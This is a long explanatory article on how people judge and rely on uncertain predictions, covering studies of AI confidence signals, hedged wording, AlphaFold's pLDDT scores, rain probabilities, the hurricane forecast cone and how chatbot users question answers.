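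Developers can reduce this disruption by changing what they train the new model to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A higher λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In tests, a moderate λ preserved more of the old model's correct answers with little loss of performance, while a very high λ made the new model noticeably worse. The slightly less accurate version may be better for users who have already learned where a model fails.

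### What people learn from the errors they see

To learn where a model is reliable, users also have to notice patterns in its failures. Bansal and colleagues report that players learned Marvin's weaknesses more easily when one or two features defined them and Marvin failed every time those features appeared. Current AI often fails on tasks that people find easy, and this pattern might be harder to learn or do more damage to trust.

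*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and earned 50 cents each time it produced the right result.

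Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. They compare the AI to a calculator, which is unlike a person but easy to predict.

The bids changed less than the AI's record did. If people had expected the success rate they had seen, the AI would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, but their bids fell by only 6. They may have had good reasons to bid differently, since writing instructions takes effort and their own instructions might have worked better or worse than the ones they had seen. The main comparisons also averaged each person's bids over all the diagrams, so they can't show whether anyone bid less only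 for the kinds of diagram the AI had got wrong.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment to study how people's beliefs about an AI's reliability change from one answer to the next. The 240 participants each completed 30 tasks in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 76% of cases the estimate changed by less than five points, and in 67% it did not change at all.

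People who left their estimates unchanged did not necessarily ignore the feedback, because the right change can be small. Someone whose 70% estimate carries as much weight as ten past results should raise it to only 73% after a correct answer, and lower it to 64% after a wrong one. After nine more results, a correct answer should add 1.5 points. Many people would not move a slider for that, and Biswas and colleagues stress that people may change their minds slightly without changing their estimates. Estimates were also more likely to change when the result was more surprising, as they should be.

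Even so, some people could have learned more about the AI's accuracy than they did. Participants who never changed an estimate were on average about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The others started equally far off but finished 21 points away. The first group saw results that were no less surprising, so a lack of evidence does not explain the difference. Rounding probably doesn't explain it either, because small adjustments should add up over ten answers.

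Participants got feedback on every answer, including those they chose not to use. They changed their estimates about as often after unused answers (33% of the time) as after used ones (30%). Users in the abstention trap never get feedback on the answers they don't use. An organisation could provide it by running the AI in the background on work that its staff do themselves and showing them how often the AI would have been right.

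## Uncertainty in the answers of language models

The wheat model can draw a band around its prediction because the prediction is a single number. If a farmer asks a language model how to treat a diseased field, the answer may be several paragraphs that name a disease, recommend a spray and give a dose. Each of these claims can be right or wrong, and a single band can't cover them all because they have no common scale.

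A single probability for a whole answer doesn't show how the uncertainty is spread across its claims. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each independently 95% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An answer with nine certain claims and one that is 60% likely to be right has the same overall probability, but its reader needs to check only one claim.

### Three sources of a probability

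A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. These probabilities measure how likely a wording is, not how likely a claim is to be true, so they can't be used directly as confidence scores. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a 45% probability to answering "Canberra", 45% to "The capital is Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". Each correct wording has a probability of only 45%, although the right city has 90% in total. A word can also have a high probability within a wrong answer. If the model answers "Sydney, in New South", the next word will almost certainly be "Wales", even though Sydney is not the capital.

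The problem mostly disappears in multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. For short written answers, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

A second signal is the confidence the model states when asked, such as "80%". This works even if the developer does not reveal word probabilities, and the model can rate each claim separately. But the number is also generated text, so it may not match the word probabilities or the tone of the original answer.

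The third signal is agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers the same question ten times and names Canberra in seven of them, the agreement is 70%. Answers can be grouped by meaning so that different wordings don't count as disagreement. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Many failures in the exam by Kelly and colleagues recurred on every try, and repetition would expose them only if the wrong answers differed.

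### How well the signals track correctness

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared word probabilities with stated confidence on the same 554 decisions. A person described a puzzle piece, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. It chose correctly 53% of the time. The researchers got its stated confidence by separately asking it how likely each piece was to be the right one.

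| Signal | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Word probabilities, rescaled using known answers | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Rescaling the probabilities or asking the model directly removed most of the overconfidence. Neither made it much easier to tell right choices from wrong ones, and the differences in AUROC were not significant. All three AUROC values are below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

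Stated confidence also reflected some causes of error better than others. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, spread their confidence over more pieces, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the spread. The model often put most of its confidence on the wrong look-alike instead of dividing it among them.

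In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models. The 15 models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They carried out tasks with several steps, such as researching a question on the web or changing a customer's flight, and then rated their own confidence. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. On the customer-service tasks, their confidence ratings also distinguished successes from failures better. This ability did not improve on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

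The customer-service result is based on only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 with errors such as wrong answer keys. Including those tasks made most models look less well calibrated, since a model that confidently solves a task seems overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times and found that models often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Agreement between runs might therefore help predict errors on such tasks, but they used it to measure reliability instead.

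A confidence signal can also be less reliable in the cases where people need it than it is on average. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before making a final choice. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right was little better than guessing. This was partly because different people had built the agents, so their scores were not comparable. In one example, an agent gave the wrong element, carbon, a confidence of 93%, while another gave the correct one, nitrogen, 87%.

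### What readers infer from the text

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's written answers convey its confidence to readers. They showed 301 Americans answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' word probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

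People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only about half of them right. People may have expected a chatbot's usual accuracy, so the overestimate could be smaller in everyday use. But that expectation can't explain why they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

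The longer the explanation, the more confident people became in the answer, but longer explanations did not help them judge it. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and a single sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, and the evidence favoured no real difference. The researchers suggest that models may write overly convincing explanations because developers train them on human ratings, and people tend to prefer detailed answers. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is an argument for it.

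The explanations in this comparison also opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence followed these phrases closely. The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording.

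Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the topics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

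Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance.

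Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges when people could also look for the answer elsewhere. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were correct. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems").

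| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Reported searching the web | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 19% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 27% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 23% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 93% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on the measures in the table, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than the separate comparisons with unhedged answers suggest.

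The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong, but the hedges still improved accuracy. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Accuracy probably improved because the hedges led some people to check the answers. They reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and a search can reveal whether the AI is right.

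First-person hedges also seem to have made people more wary of answers without a hedge. People who saw them got about 74% of the questions with unhedged answers right, compared with 64% for people who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges mostly affected the hedged answers themselves, lowering agreement to 71%, compared with 85% for unhedged answers. People's explanations fit this pattern, since they more often took "I'm not sure" as a sign of the AI's limitations and "It's not clear" as a sign of conflicting information or a difficult question.

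Extra caution was bound to help people using an AI that was wrong half the time, and people without AI did best. With an accurate AI, random hedges would lead people to waste time on checks and sometimes reject good answers. Kim and colleagues also found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again.

### Marking the answer, the steps or the words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight similar yes-or-no medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that was far weaker than those available in 2026. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the model's answer or use a built-in web search before giving their own.

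One group of 48 saw the answers alone. The second group also saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty. The fourth saw the less probable words shaded red. If a word had two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the display took their geometric mean, 60%, and showed an uncertainty of 40%.

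| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed overall | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

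No display made people more selective about which answers they relied on. Marking individual words significantly raised agreement, but by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shift would raise accuracy by almost five points, although people would be no better at spotting errors. The shading may have reassured people because most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, so even a false claim can appear with hardly any red, like "Wales" in the Sydney example.

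The step-by-step diagram reduced checking compared with no uncertainty display. Participants who saw it opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also more often reported basing their answer on the AI (74% against 68%), but they agreed with it no more often and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checks.

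People can get more answers right with fewer checks if a display shows them which answers to check. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a check finds the right answer 90% of the time. Someone who checks 30 answers at random and accepts the rest gets 56 + 27 = 83 right. If a display identifies ten doubtful answers, half of them wrong, the same person can check only those ten and get 75 + 9 = 84 right. With both the diagram and the single bar, people checked more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, as they should with a useful display. But the only significant difference between the displays in this pattern was in how often people reported using the links. The diagram did not make people more accurate or significantly faster, so any better targeting of checks brought no measurable benefit.

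The displays differed in more than their level of detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The word shading used word probabilities, while the other two used stated confidence. The diagram also gave people arguments for and against the answer, which might have reduced checking even without any percentages. The researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty uncalibrated to imitate current systems, and some participants noticed that it didn't match the quality of the answers. Better signals might have made reliance more selective, a possibility Poelitz and colleagues examined alongside their measurements of the models.

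### Hedges in a shared task

Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle task. Participants played the person giving instructions, who knew which piece they wanted but usually couldn't see which one the AI had placed. The AI had chosen the right piece in about 36% of these moves, and its messages often just repeated the instruction. Participants could accept a move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

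| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The precise description made people more selective even without any statement of uncertainty. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can see the mistake. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, which no real system could do.

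When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges using the model's own stated confidence, most of the extra benefit disappeared. On these moves, that confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong (an AUROC of 0.5). Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the 13 correct moves it flagged fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly targeted hedges can do more harm than good, but the results of the group that saw these hedges did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only descriptions.

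The harm is also hard to judge because not accepting a move could mean asking the AI to verify it, which might take only a few seconds. Participants' choices had no effect on the recorded game, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes their questions would have corrected. Random hedges helped in the medical experiment because people could follow up on them.

A model can also respond to uncertainty by asking the user for clarification. In the same puzzle, when the pieces appeared as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. GPT-5 asked about 22% of the moves where the AI in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11% of other moves. A clarifying question can get the model information it needs from the user, which a confidence score can't supply.

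The trivia matches show how people combine several uncertain answers under pressure. When a team's first answer was wrong but one of its two agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The players had in effect treated agreement as a sign of confidence, and it misled them. They made better use of the agents' track records. A team could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own, and an agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving the agents active would have.

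### Explaining where the doubt comes from

In the trivia matches, explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. People can compare a clue with what they already know. An explanation of uncertainty could help in the same way by pointing to the part of an answer that needs checking. For example, a farmer who learns that two sources give different doses for a spray can check the label, but "70% confident" doesn't tell the farmer what to check.

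Such explanations suit fact-checking because a verdict often depends on conflicting evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, includes work on explaining the sources of a fact-checking model's uncertainty and a user study of how evidence and written explanations help people check a model's verdicts.

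Sun distinguishes explanations that people find clear from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful. If a model is uncertain about the name of the disease but its explanation attributes the uncertainty to the dose, the farmer will check the dose instead of the disease.

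## Reliability information in tools people already use

Biologists, people planning around the weather and chatbot users all rely on uncertain predictions every day, but some get much more information than others about how reliable each prediction is. Nobody assigned this information at random, so it is hard to tell what difference it makes. But everyday use can reveal things that a one-hour experiment can't, such as what people still misread in a display after years of using it.

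### AlphaFold's confidence colours

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, or *residues*. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, according to *Fold or flop* (2026), and gives a confidence score for every residue. As with the wheat model's uncertainty band, users can see which parts of a prediction are more reliable.

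The score, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction would match those in an experimental structure. AlphaFold learned to make this estimate from proteins with known structures. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database, explains the levels in its training guide *pLDDT*.

| Score | Colour in the database | Usual meaning |
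|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | The protein's backbone and the side chains attached to it are both accurate |
| 70 to 90 | Cyan | The backbone is correct, but some side chains are in the wrong place |
| 50 to 70 | Yellow | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Orange | The region has no fixed shape, or AlphaFold lacks the information to predict it |

The guide also warns of two ways to misread a high score. First, each part of a protein can score high even when AlphaFold's prediction of how the parts fit together is uncertain. A second score, the predicted aligned error, covers their relative positions, and EMBL-EBI's *PAE* explains how to read it from a square plot beside the structure. Second, some proteins fold only when they attach to another molecule. For one of these, 4E-BP2, AlphaFold predicts with high confidence a spiral shape that the protein has only when attached. The attached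 form was in AlphaFold's training data.

Colours can cause confusion too. UCSF ChimeraX's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* explains that the colours in this widely used viewer change gradually with the score, while the AlphaFold database uses one colour for a wide range of scores.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested the score by laying predictions over structures that other researchers had determined with X-rays. It measured errors in ångströms (Å); the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

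| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones, even within the cyan range. But 86% of the residues in the study scored above 90 and were coloured dark blue, so a biologist who double-checked only the other colours would miss about two-thirds of the errors over 2 Å.

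These errors don't prove that the score is overconfident, because it measures local accuracy, while the comparison also counts a correctly shaped part in the wrong position as an error. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for shifts and gradual distortion, the typical difference between a predicted structure and the experimental one fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. Their test of side chains avoided this problem by attaching each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone. Where AlphaFold's confidence score was at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published structure and 7% clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. For pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. In DeepMind's own tests, the score was equally likely to be too high or too low.

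The score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) describes low-scoring regions that AlphaFold predicted mostly correctly. Few of these regions have an experimental structure to compare with, so it is hard to say how common this is.

How accurate a prediction must be depends on its use, as does the tolerance for error in Gans's model. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of 1.1 Å may hardly matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but could mislead someone working out how a drug molecule fits into a protein. They advise biologists to treat predictions as hypotheses and confirm important details by experiment. Predictions can also speed up those experiments. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that AlphaFold's predictions provided a workable starting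 point for 208 of 215 structures that had probably resisted this approach before. Researchers can then check the prediction against the X-ray data, so they don't have to take it on trust.

None of this shows how well biologists use the colours. The guide's warnings identify mistakes that are easy to make, but not how often people make them, and comparing predictions with experiments tests only how reliable the score is.

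### Chances of rain

Weather forecasters have given Americans a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s, and many people still misinterpret it. The psychologist Susan Joslyn explains in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that many take a 20% chance to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. It means that rain falls on 20% of days with the same atmospheric conditions.

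*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies on how people understand and use probabilities. In several of them, a large share of people, sometimes a majority, could not correctly explain what a chance of rain means. But the wording of the answers matters. When one study described the chance as the share of computer simulations that predict rain, the vast majority chose the right answer. A 1980 study concluded that people understand "30%" but are unsure what event it refers to. This confusion may do little harm, since someone who thinks the percentage is the share of the area that will get rain still knows that an umbrella is more useful at 60% than at 20%.

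Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with single-value forecasts found that probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, reaches the same conclusion but draws heavily on Ripberger and colleagues' work, so it adds little independent evidence.

These results are more consistent than those for AI confidence scores, perhaps because the decisions are simpler. The loan officers and radiologists in earlier experiments had to weigh the model's probability against their own judgement. Most people have no rain forecast of their own, so they only have to decide whether the risk is high enough to act on. Everyday use can't confirm that probabilities improve decisions, because everyone in a region gets the same forecast, leaving no comparison group.

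Ripberger and colleagues also found that people can lose trust in a forecast when they are reminded in general terms that nobody can be sure what will happen. Such reminders don't show them which forecasts to doubt.

### The hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone showing where the storm's centre will probably go over the next five days. According to the Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026), forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors from the previous five years, and then join the circles to form the cone. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius grows from 72 kilometres one day ahead to 370 kilometres five days ahead.

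The cone therefore shows that later positions are less certain, but not whether this storm is harder to predict than others. Every storm in the same ocean gets circles of the same sizes all season, much as every game in the sports experiments had an interval of the same width. The cone also covers only the storm's centre, so dangerous wind and flooding can extend well beyond it.

*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how people misread the cone in 2004, when five named storms hit the state. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 2,847 Florida residents, many of whom still misread the cone. In the survey, 48% wrongly believed that the cone shows every possible path of the storm's centre, and 48%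 wrongly believed that forecasters expect no damage outside it. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

The questions were true or false, so people who guessed would be wrong half the time and get all four right 6% of the time. The 48% may include many people who were guessing, as well as people who firmly believed the wrong answer. Some respondents may not have read the questions carefully, since slightly more were "most worried" by the symbol for a tropical depression than by the one for a major hurricane. The sample was also younger and better educated than Florida as a whole. But even if many of the wrong answers were guesses, the people who guessed did not understand the cone.

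Misreading the cone matters most near its edge. According to Millet (2022), some people feel safer just outside it. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, gives the example of Hurricane Ian, which killed at least 161 people in 2022. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the official forecast track pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Ian instead came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the cone's right-hand edge, and caused major flooding well outside the cone.

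Fort Myers is in Lee County, which ordered an evacuation only the day before landfall. PolitiFact reports that Florida's governor and county officials said they too had used the cone to judge whether to evacuate, although each map carried a disclaimer and experts advise against using it that way. CNN (2022) reports that the day before the order, the county manager called the centre of the cone "the best place to be" three or four days ahead, saying the storm would never follow that path. Although a storm is unlikely to pass exactly over the forecast point, the points around it are usually no more likely to be hit.

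During Hurricane Ian, people misused the forecast map despite its disclaimer, so a disclaimer isn't enough to prevent misuse. It's unclear whether a better map would have led to an earlier evacuation, because the forecast itself changed as the storm approached and officials had other information to consider.

Forecasters could widen the cone, but then more people would repeatedly be inside it without being hit. In 2026 the Center began testing a different cone, described in *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026). The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles, because forecasters make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction. Each ellipse is meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. According to Henson, this makes the cone longer but only slightly wider.

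The 90% figure will need checking against real storms. Forecasters set one axis of the ellipse using the 90th percentile of speed errors and the other using the 90th percentile of direction errors. If the axes match those percentiles exactly and the two kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time. Even a cone with true 90% coverage would miss some storms and leave out damage far from the centre, and people could still mistake its edge for the limit of danger.

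### What chatbot users see and question

A chatbot user typically sees an answer and a general notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help the user tell correct answers from incorrect ones. To judge whether a particular answer is reliable, the user has to go by its wording, its sources or their own checks.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users respond to these answers in 98,007 real conversations from two collections. One contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. The other contains ChatGPT conversations, up to July 2025, from American users who agreed to have them recorded. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and had a language model classify the messages.

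In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Biswas and Lin counted a response as *checking* if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and as *challenging* if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users did one or the other in 28.7% of these responses and carried on without doing either in the rest.

The answers often mentioned evidence without linking to it. About 32% referred to research, experts, reports or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only about two-thirds of a small sample of the detected references. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because saved conversations can leave out sources that users saw on screen. For example, only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers contained a web address, though Perplexity is a search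 tool that displays its sources.

Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more than other answers. After allowing for topic, length and model, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher for hedged answers, which would mean 16.5 checks for every 100 acceptances instead of 15. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. The differences were larger for disclaimers (47% for checks and 67% for challenges) and for refusals (83% and 109%).

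These are associations, so they don't show that the wording prompted the questions. A difficult question may make both the model hedge and the user doubtful. When Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, people reported searching the web more often when an answer was hedged. Chat records would miss most of that effect because they don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who confirmed an answer on another website before carrying on would be counted as accepting it.

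The records also leave out answers that got no reply, which usually include the last one in a conversation. A user may have accepted that answer, or given up on the chatbot because of it. People who share their conversations may not be typical users. The classification also adds some error, since the only human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks or challenges the model missed.

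Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were right, so the records show how often people express doubt but not whether they are calibrated users. A rate of 28.7% would be excellent if users questioned mainly wrong answers, but of little use if they questioned answers at random. Even when a user asks "Are you sure?" about a wrong answer, the question only goes back to the system that gave it.

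### Feedback, training and stable tasks

The four cases differ in several ways that could affect how well people use information about reliability.

| | Reliability shown | How forecasters or developers can test it | Feedback to the user | Task | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Score for each residue | Compare with experimental structures | Only after an experiment | Always the same | Scientists with training guides |
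| Chance of rain | Probability for each forecast | Count how often it rains | Within a day or so | Always the same | The public |
| Hurricane cone | Range with the same width for every storm | Compare with storms' actual paths | Rare in any one place | Always the same | The public and officials |
| Chatbot | Same notice for every answer | No score to test | Often none | Changes with each question | The public |

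A confidence score is easier to test when a tool does the same task every time. AlphaFold always predicts protein structures, so researchers can collect thousands of residues with a score above 90 and count the errors. A chatbot may write a poem and then explain a tax rule, so its developers would have to test a score separately on many kinds of task.

The Hurricane Center checks its forecast errors every year, but people still misread the cone, so testing a score isn't enough to make people understand it. People get far more practice with rain forecasts, which come from the same weather service and reach the same public. Someone who hears "30%" many times a year can learn roughly what it means without being able to define it, while a Floridian may see only a few storms approach in a decade. The cone is also harder to read than a single percentage, so we can't tell from this comparison how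 much of the difference in understanding is due to practice.

AlphaFold users get little quick feedback, but they have training and can often run an experiment when a detail matters. Chatbot users usually have neither advantage. The main exception is technical work, where running code can quickly show whether an answer was wrong. Among the longer conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 14.0% of those about technical help were in the top tenth for how much users questioned answers, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Quick feedback may explain part of this gap, but people who ask for technical help may also be more inclined to question answers.
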